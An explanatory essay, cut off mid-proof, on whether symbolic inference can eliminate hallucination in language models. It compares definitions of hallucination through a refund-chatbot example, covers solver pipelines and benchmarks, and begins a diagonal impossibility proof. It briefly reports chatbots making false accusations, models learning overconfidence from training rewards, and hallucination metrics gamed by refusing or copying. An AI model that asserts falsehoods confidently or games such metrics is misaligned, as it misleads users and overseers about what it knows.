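# Can symbolic inference eliminate hallucination in language-model systems?

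## How symbolic inference is joined to a language model

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn patterns from large numbers of examples, with symbolic systems, which store explicit facts and rules and derive conclusions from them by steps that a program can check. Databases with query rules, logic solvers and the proof checkers that some mathematicians use are all symbolic systems. Much of the current interest in the combination comes from the fact that large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state things that are false or that their source material does not support. People call this hallucination, though they disagree about exactly what the word covers. Because a symbolic system derives only what follows from its facts and rules, some researchers hope to eliminate hallucination by joining one to a language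 model.

### Why fluent text need not be true

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats. The model learns to assign these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token across huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. It consists of examples of fluent language, which the model learns to approximate.

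This is enough for spelling, which follows regular patterns, and large models rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket open. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's date of birth appears rarely or never in the training text, the model can't work it out from the surrounding words. Some date is still the most likely text to follow "was born on", however. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, it gave three different dates, all wrong. When they asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, it confidently gave three wrong titles. Newer models make fewer such errors, but OpenAI still describes them as a fundamental challenge for every large language model.

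### Facts, rules and entailment

Symbolic inference works from a stock of premises that somebody has written down. Barua, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate it with the oldest example in logic:

> All humans are mortal.
>
> Socrates is human.
>
> Therefore Socrates is mortal.

The top line is a rule, written ∀x (Human(x) → Mortal(x)) in logical notation, which means that for every x, if x is human, then x is mortal. The middle line is a fact, Human(Socrates). A program substitutes Socrates for x and derives Mortal(Socrates). The premises entail this conclusion, which means that it is true in every situation where they are all true. An inference procedure is sound if it derives only conclusions that its premises entail.

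A solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. To test whether the two premises entail that Socrates is mortal, the user gives the solver the premises and the denial of the conclusion, "Socrates is not mortal". The three cannot all be true, so the premises entail the conclusion. If the premises are compatible with both a statement and its denial, they do not settle whether the statement is true, and the system can return "unknown". The Socrates program gives this answer when asked whether Socrates was bald.

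None of this makes the premises true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that if every toaster is made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, then every toaster is a time-travel device. The conclusion is absurd, even though it follows from the premises. Philosophers would not call this argument sound, because they reserve the word for valid arguments with true premises. Mathematical logicians apply it to a whole system of rules, regardless of the premises, and computer scientists use "sound inference" in the same way. The two uses are easy to confuse. Barua and colleagues describe soundness as "no false conclusions", which holds only when the premises are true.

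False premises are often rules with exceptions. The computer scientist Doug Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to write common sense down as logic, and it now holds more than 25 million axioms. One of its early rules was that people love their children, which is true of most people but not all. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says such exceptions reduce accuracy, and she thinks that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea".

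### Where the symbolic part can stand

Engineers can use a symbolic system before a language model writes, while it writes, in place of the model's reasoning, or after the model has finished.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up relevant records before the model writes and places them in the prompt. The records can come from a database or a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. A program can also put rules in the prompt. *VERAFI* (2025), a system for financial questions, turns policies into formal expressions and gives them to the model, along with plain-English versions, to guide its reasoning. Even if the lookup is exact, the model still writes its answer by predicting one token after another. Barua and colleagues warn that the model can misinterpret the retrieved material or reason from premises it has made up.

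Symbolic constraints can restrict a language model's output as it generates each token. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes layers that assign zero probability to any output that might violate a constraint. Developers use this method to make models follow a grammar, such as that of a programming language. The method guarantees that the output satisfies the constraint, but such constraints mostly specify form. A grammar that requires a date in a certain place will accept any date, including an incorrect birthday.

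A symbolic program can also take over the inference. The language model then translates the problem into logic or code, and a solver or an interpreter works out the answer. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes this division of work as the core idea of the field. It also lists a related method, SymbCoT, which translates the problem into symbols but leaves the reasoning to the language model. Symbolic notation alone does not guarantee that the reasoning steps are valid.

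The remaining arrangement lets the model write freely and checks the text afterwards. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which the company advertises as up to 99% accurate, compare a chatbot's answers with a formal version of a customer's policies. Checking an answer often takes far less computation than finding one. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) illustrates this with Sudoku. Finding a solution may require a search that grows exponentially with the size of the grid, while checking a finished grid takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of cells. An unreliable generator can therefore make any number of guesses, provided that the system releases only those that pass the check. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) applies the same idea to software. An agent built on a language model proposes pieces of a proof, and a verifier examines each one. A bad proposal cannot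 make the verifier unsound.

In another survey, *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) sort systems by which part helps the other: symbolic methods that improve a language model, language models that serve a symbolic method, and combinations of both. Their scheme can also include training, which the four positions leave out. Developers can have a solver produce correct worked solutions and train a language model on them. The model may then reason better, but no symbolic program runs when it answers a user's question.

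### The path of a question

Solvers cannot process English and few users can read logic, so a system that relies on a solver for inference must translate the problem into logic and the result back into English. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind built around language models. Its three stages amount to formalisation, decision and narration. One of the paper's sample rules, about a light bulb, illustrates each stage.

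| Step | Who carries it out | The light-bulb example | Does sound inference cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalisation | Language model | "A complete circuit with the bulb in it makes the bulb glow" becomes Complete(Circuit, True) ∧ Has(Circuit, LightBulb) → Glowing(LightBulb, True) | No |
| Decision | Solver | From this rule and the facts that the circuit is complete and has the bulb, the solver derives Glowing(LightBulb, True) | Yes |
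| Narration | Fixed template or language model | "Yes, the bulb is glowing." | No |

Pan and colleagues state that the reasoning is faithful as long as the problem is formulated correctly. The solver helps with only one of the two ways a formulation can go wrong. If the model writes a formula that breaks the rules of the notation, the solver returns an error message, which *Logic-LM* sends back to the model for another attempt. If the formula follows the rules but means something different from the original sentence, the solver produces no error message and correctly solves a different problem from the one posed.

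There are many ways to mistranslate English into formal logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy pairs "Tony is a ferocious tiger" with "Clinton is a lame duck". The two sentences have the same grammar, but only the first implies that its subject is an animal. In 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked GPT-3, now a very old model, to translate into Cyc code a question about touching a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. Scientific American reports that the output looked so much like proper code that it amazed the Cyc team, until they noticed that it represented the date as the thing touching the object.

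Errors shift in the same way when the input is an image. In NeurASP, a system that Kong and colleagues discuss, a neural network reads the digits from a picture of a Sudoku puzzle and a logic solver fills in the grid. Every completed grid obeys the rules of Sudoku and fits the digits that the network reported. But if the network reads a 7 as a 1, the solver works on a different puzzle from the one in the picture.

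Narrating the solver's output is sometimes easy. If the solver finds that the premises entail the statement, a fixed rule can print "true". But one of the solver outputs in *Logic-LM* is {convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3}, and the user needs to be told that the convertible is the oldest. The output doesn't specify whether 1 means oldest or newest, so the narrator has to carry that over from the original problem, a step the solver doesn't control.

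Software verification has the same limits. *Neuro-Formal Verification* describes translating a program into a language that has a mature verifier and proving properties of the translation. The paper does not call the whole workflow end-to-end verification, because nobody has formally proved that all the translations are correct, or that the description of the program's environment is.

### The case for rules, and a reply

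In a 2025 article for The Conversation, Artur d'Avila Garcez, a professor of computer science at City St George's, University of London, makes a bold case for symbolic inference as a cure for hallucination. He argues that language models go wrong because their conclusions rest on probabilities, and that developers cannot fix this one error at a time. He cites a US law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of misconduct. By his account, OpenAI apparently responded by stopping the chatbot from answering any questions about the man.

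He proposes adding rules. Some are logical, such as "if it's raining then everything outside is normally wet", and some are mathematical, such as if a = b and b = c, then a = c. Others define words and symbols. People would write some of the rules, and the system would extract others from what it had learned. He writes that the result should be "an AI that will never hallucinate".

In *Neurosymbolic AI*, published that December, d'Avila Garcez (2025) argues at greater length that small errors can compound because a language model repeatedly applies the same approximate calculation to its own output. If each step in a chain of reasoning were right 99 times in 100, independently of the others, a chain of fifty steps would be entirely right only about 60 times in 100. By contrast, a program that applies the rules A → B, B → C and C → D gets from A to D without losing accuracy, and a chain of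 fifty such rules is as reliable as a chain of three. His example of a question with several steps is to name the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The system must first find that the singer is Stevie Wonder, and then look up his mother.

Rules also apply beyond the examples they came from. A network that has compared a few towers of blocks may fail on taller ones. A system that has extracted the general rule, that if A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A is greater than C, can apply it to towers of any height and to numbers. D'Avila Garcez wants this to happen during training, in what he calls the neurosymbolic cycle: extract rules from a partly trained network, reason about them formally, put the results back into the network, and train further. This is more ambitious than attaching a solver to a finished chatbot, though he counts both as neurosymbolic.

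Kong and colleagues use Sudoku results to make a narrower case for symbolic integration. SATNet, a neural network that learned Sudoku from examples, solved 98.3% of test puzzles that resembled its training set, with 31 to 42 digits already filled in, but only 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34 digits filled in. A stronger network, AKOrN, reached 89.5% on the sparser puzzles after generating 4,096 attempts at each one. They also argue that accuracy, as an average over many answers, doesn't show whether a particular answer is correct, whereas a checker can verify that answer. They recommend symbolic integration where people can specify hard constraints, where checking an answer takes much less computation than finding one, and where violations have serious consequences. Sudoku meets the first two conditions about as well as any task could.

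D'Avila Garcez writes that the approach is easiest in niche areas, where people can define the rules clearly, and that general-purpose models need more research. His examples of niche systems are AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and AlphaGeometry, which solves competition geometry problems. The December paper calls rule extraction the main bottleneck and, for networks as large as today's language models, "a daunting task, if not impossible". Extracted rules describe the network only approximately. Whether they also describe the world is a separate and harder question, on which d'Avila Garcez offers hope of gradual improvement but no guarantee.

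By August 2026 he and sixteen co-authors (Chiatti and colleagues) were making the case in more measured terms, writing of assurances relative to stated requirements. They note that when a language model calls external tools, reliability depends on more than the correctness of the tool. The model also has to select the right tool and use its output properly, and both steps are often brittle.

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who won the 2024 Turing Award, doubts that adding symbolic inference to language models is wise. His 2019 essay "The bitter lesson" argues that researchers since the 1950s have kept trying to build human insight into their machines, and that methods relying on search, learning and large amounts of computation have repeatedly outperformed these efforts. For example, chess programs built on human strategy lost to programs that used far less of it. His argument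 is about handcrafted knowledge in general, not hallucination specifically. Critics answer that Stockfish, the best chess program today, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of permitted moves. Sutton has not changed his mind, and told Nature, in a feature that Scientific American republished, that adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is "probably a mistake".

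## What counts as a hallucination

Whether symbolic inference can eliminate hallucination depends partly on what counts as hallucination. Researchers have published several conflicting definitions, which differ mostly in the reference an evaluator judges an output against. The reference may be a source document, a database, a set of rules or the facts of the world.

A small example shows how much the choice matters. A shop gives its chatbot a policy under which refunds arrive within 14 days of a cancellation. The law sets a limit of 7 days, which the policy does not mention. The chatbot gives customers five replies:

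- "Refunds arrive within 14 days."
- "Refunds arrive within 30 days."
- "Refunds arrive by bank transfer." This is true, but it is not in the policy.
- "If you cancel on 1 March, you are paid by 18 March at the latest." Fourteen days after 1 March is 15 March, so this reply contains a slip in arithmetic.
- "I don't know." The customer had asked how long a refund takes.

We assume that each of the first four replies answers the customer's question, and that customers take any time limit to be the shop's deadline for paying them the money.

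### Statements the source does not support

Computer-vision researchers were the first to use the term "hallucination", and in a positive sense. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to work by Baker and Kanade on sharpening low-resolution images, where invented detail was the aim. The term took on its present, unfavourable sense when researchers applied it to machine translations that had nothing to do with the original sentence, and summarisation researchers then adopted it.

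Most later definitions build on the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020). The paper counts a summary as hallucinated if any stretch of it is "not supported by the input document". Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document are not hallucinations. A hallucination is intrinsic if it misrepresents material in the document, and extrinsic if it adds material that is not there.

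One test article used by Maynez and colleagues reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. A summary that called Khan a "former London mayor" contained an intrinsic hallucination, because it combined terms from the article in a way the article did not support. Another summary called the candidate Nigel Goldsmith, which was an extrinsic hallucination because the name Nigel does not appear in the article. A third gave the year of the election as 2016. This was also extrinsic, but Maynez and colleagues call it a factual hallucination because the year was correct.

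To measure how common hallucinations were, Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators read journalists' and four automatic systems' one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Depending on the system, 73.1% to 79.3% of the automatic summaries contained a hallucination. So did 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, because journalists add things they know. The journalists' additions were presumably true, whereas over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were false. The definition therefore did not distinguish true additions from false ones. The researchers concluded that hallucinations in a summary are acceptable if they are true and improve it, though they acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this.

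Two years later Ji and colleagues described the standard definition as "generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They kept the terms intrinsic and extrinsic but changed their meanings. An intrinsic hallucination now contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 and the source gives 2019. An extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by the source. "Nigel Goldsmith" therefore changes from extrinsic to intrinsic, since the article gives the man's name as Zac. The reply "within 30 days" is also extrinsic on the 2020 definition, because the figure 30 is not in the policy, and intrinsic on the 2022 one, because it contradicts the policy. Rates of intrinsic hallucination in two papers may therefore measure different things.

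Neither definition depends on whether a statement is true. Ji and colleagues count it as hallucination when a model reproduces somebody's real telephone number from its training text, because the number was not in the source. They use a separate word, factuality, for truth. In these terms, a faithfulness error contradicts the source the model was meant to use or goes beyond what that source supports, while a factuality error is a false statement about the world.

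### Statements that are false of the world

People often ask chatbots questions without supplying any document, which leaves no source for the answer to depart from. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, widened the definition to suit. Their "factuality hallucination" covers statements that contradict known facts, such as that Thomas Edison invented the telephone, and statements that nobody can verify, such as that the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the Parisian tiger, an animal that never existed. Their "faithfulness hallucination" has three subtypes:

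- The output ignores the instruction. Asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, the model answers that it is Paris.
- The output conflicts with the context. A passage puts the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region, and the summary puts it in the mountains.
- The output is logically inconsistent. The model reduces 2x + 3 = 11 to 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3.

Under this scheme, the reply "within 14 days" is faithful but false. If the chatbot had answered "within 7 days", it would have given the true deadline but been unfaithful to its source. No plain statement of the deadline can be both faithful and true. A statement about the policy can be both, such as "Our policy is to pay refunds within 14 days", although it could still mislead a customer about their rights.

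Other surveys define hallucination more broadly. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it as fluent content that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence", so a hallucination can be true if external evidence doesn't support it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) includes confusion about time and even ethical violations, which makes the term broad enough to cover most of the ways a chatbot's output can be bad.

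In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object to this widening, arguing that factuality and hallucination are separate problems. Measuring factuality requires an authority on what is true, which can be difficult and controversial to supply. They define hallucination as inconsistency with what the model had access to, which is its input and training data. They keep Ji's terms but change what each is measured against. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic one with the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also separates hallucination from factuality.

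Their examples concern the Olympics. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games. That answer was false by the end of 2024, but it is not a hallucination because it matches the training data. Another model is given a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and a user asks where the document says they were held. The model answers Paris, which is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

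This proposal is hard to apply because few people outside the companies that build models can inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by assuming that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia. They also ask about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, which no training text could describe. They exempt any statement that some part of the training data supports. Under this rule, a model that credits Edison with inventing the light bulb, a common misconception, would not be hallucinating, though Huang and colleagues use the same claim as an example of a hallucination.

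### True statements without support

A stricter view requires a model to have grounds for what it states, even when the statement is true. In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as any response to a query q that falls outside a set F(q) of acceptable responses. Proofs that hallucination is unavoidable use similar constructions. Li, Wang and colleagues add a special case, "procedural hallucination", in which all the statements in a response are true but nothing in the training data supports them. They argue that such correctness is coincidental, and that a process with no connection to its evidence is unreliable even when it is right.

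The concern would be familiar to lawyers, since a correct statement of the law is of little use in court if the case cited for it is irrelevant. But Li and colleagues' formula is stricter than their argument requires, because it requires a single item of training text to support the statement. Take d'Avila Garcez's question about the mother of the singer of "Superstition". If one training text names the singer and another names his mother, no single text supports the answer, so a model's answer would count as a procedural hallucination even if the model correctly combined the two. Read literally, the formula rules out the chained inference that symbolic systems are good at. This is probably an accident of notation, since the accompanying prose refers to flawed reasoning and missing evidence.

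The survey also uses "faithfulness" in an unusual sense, to mean meeting the query's requirements. In its example, a user asks when Joe Biden took office and whom he defeated, and a reply that gives the correct date but omits the opponent counts as a mild hallucination. By that standard, "I don't know" is also a hallucination, since it meets none of the query's requirements. Li and colleagues probably don't want this result, because elsewhere they criticise training that pushes models to answer questions beyond their knowledge.

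### Hallucination as inaccurate world modelling

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) tries to bring all of these definitions under one scheme. It starts with an example in which a model receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering might not, because it is true.

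Their definition is that hallucination is inaccurate world modelling that a user can observe in the output. Before applying it, an evaluator has to specify four things:

- The reference world, W, fixes what is true for the task. Formally it consists of possible states, possible histories of the interaction, and rules for which combinations are allowed. It can be a document, a database, a simulator or a program.
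- The view, V, is the part of that world available to the model.
- The conflict policy, P, determines which source prevails when sources disagree.
- The truth function, T, labels each claim true, false or unknown, given the world, the input and the conflict policy.

An output is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that the truth function labels false. The reply in the Holmes case is a hallucination if the passage prevails over outside knowledge, but not if real-world facts prevail. Likewise, the refund reply "within 14 days" is true if the shop's policy is the whole reference world and false if the law prevails. In that last case, the reply is a hallucination even though the chatbot was not shown the law, just as a wrong answer about a Nobel Prize is a hallucination when the model has no documents to consult.

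The evaluator must also decide how to split an output into claims. Liu and colleagues warn that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, and that only a definite figure, such as "70% likely", can be tested.

Their definition of hallucination excludes several kinds of error, including planning errors and incentive problems. Suppose an automated agent is paying a bill on a web page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If its output refers to a "Submit" button, it is hallucinating, because there is no such button. If its output describes the page correctly but it presses "Cancel", it has made a planning error. A model that has learned to sound confident because its training rewarded confident answers has an incentive problem.

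One advantage of the scheme is that a program can work out the labels in some worlds. In chess, for example, it can use the position and the rules to check the claim that White can capture Black's queen in one move. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on this principle, with 839 questions about grid-shaped game worlds, 350 about chess positions and 529 about sessions in which an agent typed commands into a Linux computer. The correct answers come from the game simulator for the grids and from a chess engine for the chess positions. For the Linux sessions, GPT-5.4 wrote the questions from records of how the files had changed, and the same process produced the expected answers. Fixed rules are used to mark responses to all the Linux questions, but the labels depend partly on whether a language model read the records correctly.

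GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since superseded, got 0.4% of the grid questions wrong when the answer was directly visible and 25.3% wrong when it had to work out the consequences of fire, floods or moving through the grid. On the Linux sessions, it did worst when the correct answer was that the record did not settle the matter, getting 23.1% of those questions wrong. Adding correct information to the view did not reliably help. On one kind of grid question, Claude Opus 4.6 got 42.0% wrong with an accurate notice board present and 28.4% wrong without one.

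The benchmark treats more answers as hallucinations than its underlying definition does. Under the definition, a claim labelled "unknown" is not a hallucination, yet the benchmark penalises a definite answer where the evidence is insufficient. One can defend this by arguing that a definite answer falsely implies that the evidence is sufficient. For the Linux sessions, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers, so an unnecessary "cannot determine" presumably adds to it, even though it asserts nothing false about the files.

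### Verdicts on the refund replies

The table applies each definition to the five replies. Since the unified definition requires a choice of reference world, it has two rows.

| Definition | "Within 14 days" | "Within 30 days" | "By bank transfer" | "By 18 March" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | No | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, extrinsic but true | Yes, intrinsic | No |
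| Ji and colleagues | No | Yes, intrinsic | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, intrinsic | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes, factuality | Yes, both types | Unclear | Yes, both types | No |
| Bang and colleagues | No | Yes, intrinsic | Depends on the training data | Yes, intrinsic | No |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, factual | Yes, factual | Yes, if no training text supports it | Yes, factual | Yes, read literally |
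| Liu and colleagues, policy as reference | No | Yes | No, unknown | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues, law prevails | Yes | Yes | No, true | Yes | No |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Huang and colleagues define a context error as a departure from the context, and it is unclear whether a true addition counts as one. Bang and colleagues at one point count anything the input does not support as an intrinsic hallucination, which would include the bank transfer whatever the training data contained.

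Every definition counts "within 30 days" and "by 18 March" as hallucinations, but only some count "within 14 days" as one. That answer could do harm, since a customer who believes it may wait a week longer than the law allows. A company could report a hallucination rate of zero by the standard of Maynez, Ji or Bang and still give that answer to everyone who asks.

### Where the definitions divide

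For symbolic inference, the most important question of definition is whether errors of reasoning count as hallucinations. Huang and Li both give logical inconsistency its own category. The unified definition doesn't, but it still counts a reasoning error that leads to a false claim. One reason to count these errors is that a customer who receives the wrong date is equally inconvenienced whether the chatbot miscounted the days or made the date up. But the two errors have different causes and need different fixes. A calculator would correct "18 March" but not an invented birthday. If reasoning errors count, a developer can report a large fall in hallucination by sending all arithmetic to a program, without preventing any invented facts. People also make reasoning errors, and we don't usually call those hallucinations. For example, in discussing their own equation, Huang and colleagues give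 the model's wrong answer as x = 4, which is the correct answer.

Huang and colleagues include outdated answers among the errors that occur when a question goes beyond a model's knowledge, but Bang and colleagues argue that an answer consistent with the training data is not a hallucination just because the world has changed. Under the unified definition, the evaluator would specify a date for the reference world. Replacing the model's memory with a database does not solve the problem, because somebody still has to update the database. If parliament shortens the refund limit and nobody edits the shop's rules, a sound inference from those rules will give the old limit.

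Definitions of hallucination differ on true guesses because some judge the answer and others judge the process that produced it. A chatbot that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 attempts. A pure factuality test would accept that correct answer. Li and colleagues would call it a procedural hallucination, and Bang and colleagues would call it an extrinsic one if nothing in the training data supported it. Judging the process seems better for deciding whether to trust a system, since a process that guesses one date correctly will almost always get the next one wrong. It is much harder to do, though, because an evaluator can look up a birthday but would have to search the entire training set to show that no text contained it.

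Fiction is a problem for any definition that treats additions as errors. Maynez and colleagues write that open-ended generation, such as continuing a story, requires a model to hallucinate. Ji and colleagues note that researchers tolerate more hallucination in casual conversation than in summaries, because a chatbot is also supposed to be engaging. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) allows additions in creative work provided that they "do not introduce false facts", but most novels do not meet that condition. The unified definition works better for fiction because the reference world can be fictional. In a Sherlock Holmes story, for example, Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, so a sentence saying he lives in Oxford would be an error.

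The last boundary concerns confidence. Many researchers, including those at OpenAI, think of hallucination mainly as answering when the model should have expressed doubt. Liu and colleagues summarise this position as holding that some errors are inevitable after pretraining, and that they become hallucinations because later training marks answers only as right or wrong and gives no credit for "I don't know". The proposed remedy is calibration, so that about 70% of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are correct. Liu and colleagues agree that this helps, but argue that it leaves the underlying errors in place. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill online may have an internal picture of the web page that leaves out a button that is really there. If the agent is well calibrated, it will avoid a false statement by reporting that it is unsure how to proceed, but it still won't have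 paid the bill.

Each side is partly right about the refund chatbot. "I don't know" is better for the customer than "within 30 days", so expressing doubt has value. But the answer was in the policy, and a chatbot that answered every question with "I don't know" would pass almost every test in the table.

### The dispute over the word

Some critics would drop the word "hallucination". In psychology, a hallucination is a perception that occurs without an external stimulus, and a language model generating text is not perceiving anything. Ji and colleagues defend the comparison because a hallucination feels real to the person who has it, and hallucinated text is likewise hard to tell from genuine text. This describes the effect on readers well enough, but it has little to do with how the model produces the text.

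"Confabulation" is one proposed replacement for "hallucination". Neurologists use it for patients with damaged memories who fill the gaps with invented events, without meaning to deceive anyone. Beren Millidge applied it to language models in a 2023 post, which Liu and colleagues cite. The word suits the invented birthdays from OpenAI's experiment, and Bang and colleagues use the verb "confabulating" for a model's description of the nonexistent bookshop. It fits less well when a chatbot has the 14-day policy in its prompt and answers "30 days", because there is no gap to fill. An arithmetic slip is not a false memory either. Like "hallucination", "confabulation" is a clinical term and may suggest a human mind. Liu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to replace a term as established as "hallucination".

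Another candidate comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent to whether a statement is true, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, applies this idea to chatbots. They worry that the word "hallucination" suggests a machine that misperceives its sources and could be fixed by connecting it to better ones. They argue that a model connected to a database still produces likely-sounding text, and that the database only makes the text more convincing. This is a fair warning about systems in which the model writes the final answer, but it applies less to those in which a solver works out the answer and a fixed template prints it.

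One objection to calling a language model's output bullshit is that Frankfurt thought bullshitters misrepresent what they are up to, which seems to require intentions. *The Polite Liar* (2025) replies that any process that rewards convincing statements regardless of their accuracy works the same way, and calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter". *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a distinction between hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's motives, and soft bullshit, which involves only indifference to truth. A program without intentions could produce only the soft kind.

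It is also uncertain how indifferent the models are to truth. Huang and colleagues cite studies that found information about a statement's truth in a model's internal activity, even when the output did not match it. *Machine Bullshit* proposes a numerical Bullshit Index to measure the indifference, so the question can at least be studied experimentally. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that Frankfurt's charge does not fit a chatbot that apologises for its mistakes, however hollow the apology, because an apology does not aim at truth in the way an assertion does. The paper also mentions an alternative account by Cohen, which considers the content of an utterance rather than the intent behind it.

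The main drawback of using "bullshit" to measure a cure for hallucination is that the term also applies to true statements. Frankfurt wrote that bullshit "need not be false". If everything a language model produces is bullshit, then "within 14 days" and "within 30 days" are both bullshit, whichever is correct, and a checker could reduce the amount only by preventing the model from writing the text.

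### What elimination would require

Under Maynez and Ji's definitions, eliminating hallucination means releasing only statements the source supports. A logical check could do this in principle. If engineers correctly translate the policy and the reply into logic, a solver can test whether the policy entails the reply, and the system releases the reply only if it does. "By bank transfer" fails the test because nothing in the policy rules out payment by cheque.

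But the translation has to be exact. Suppose an engineer writes the policy as "the number of days until payment is at most 14" and the chatbot's reply as "the number of days until payment is at most 30". The policy entails the reply, because anyone paid within 14 days has also been paid within 30. The solver correctly approves the reply, but the customer still gets the wrong deadline. "By 18 March" passes in the same way. To catch these errors, the engineer has to write both sentences as statements about the deadline itself, which cannot be both 14 days and 30.

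A useless system can also easily avoid unsupported statements. Maynez and colleagues note that anyone can game an entailment test by copying the document's first sentence, which the document always entails. A system that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no unsupported statements either. A claim to have eliminated hallucination in this sense therefore means little without the system's coverage, the share of questions it answers.

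A logical check alone cannot ensure factuality, because the premises also have to be true. A checker that contains only the shop's policy will approve the reply "within 14 days" every time. If an engineer adds the 7-day rule and gives it priority, the checker will reject that reply. This works only for facts that somebody has written down correctly and kept up to date.

Bang's definition would include the training data among the premises. Training text contains contradictions, and in classical logic contradictory premises entail every statement, so a solver that used all the training data as premises would approve anything. A solver that checked statements against each document separately would avoid contradictions between documents, but it would approve any myth that a single document contained.

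Symbolic systems suit Li's demand for support in one respect, because a derivation lists the premises and steps that support a true conclusion. But engineers supply those premises, whereas Li's formula refers to the model's training text. If "I don't know" also counts as a failure, eliminating hallucination would require an acceptable answer to every question, which checking individual answers cannot provide.

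The unified definition is less strict in one respect. It counts only false claims as hallucinations, so a checker can accept any claim that the reference world does not rule out. "By bank transfer" would pass, as would any invented claim on a subject the reference does not cover. In chess, or for questions that a complete database settles, few claims remain unknown and a program can compute the labels, so a system can eliminate hallucination in this sense if it extracts and translates the claims correctly. Open questions about the world have no complete reference. For these, Liu and colleagues would use a limited and dated one, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, and judge whether an answer is consistent with it.

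## Impossibility proofs and the simple systems that escape them

Several researchers have published proofs that hallucination is inevitable, but the two papers behind most of this debate do not rule out a system that never states anything false. The two papers start from different definitions and prove different things. Surveys often repeat the conclusion in its strongest form, which would mean that no database or logic solver can eliminate hallucination. Cossio, for example, calls hallucination a limitation "rooted in the very nature of computability" and concludes that developers should try to reduce and manage it rather than remove it.

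### A truth chosen to contradict every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a "formal world" to avoid defining truth in the real world. There, a function f gives exactly one correct answer, f(s), to every question s, and f is computable, meaning that some program can work it out. The language model h is also a computable function, and it answers any question in a finite number of steps. During training it receives a stream of questions with their correct answers, and hᵢ is the model after i examples.

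The model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage i, there is some question s for which hᵢ(s) ≠ f(s). To avoid hallucination, a model must therefore reach a stage at which it answers every possible question correctly.

The proof is a diagonal argument, a technique that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It has four steps:

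1. List all the models, with a separate entry for each stage of each model's training.
2. List all the possible questions.
3. Draw a table with a row for each entry and a column for each question, and fill in the answers.
4. Go down the diagonal, and choose a correct answer to each question that differs from the answer on the diagonal.

Here is a small corner of such a table, for questions whose answers are numbers. The diagonal is in bold.

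| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 8 | 6 |
| Model B | 2 | **7** | 1 |
| Model C | 4 | 3 | **5** |
| Truth, version 1: the diagonal answer plus one | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Truth, version 2: one more than the largest answer on or above the diagonal | 5 | 9 | 7 |

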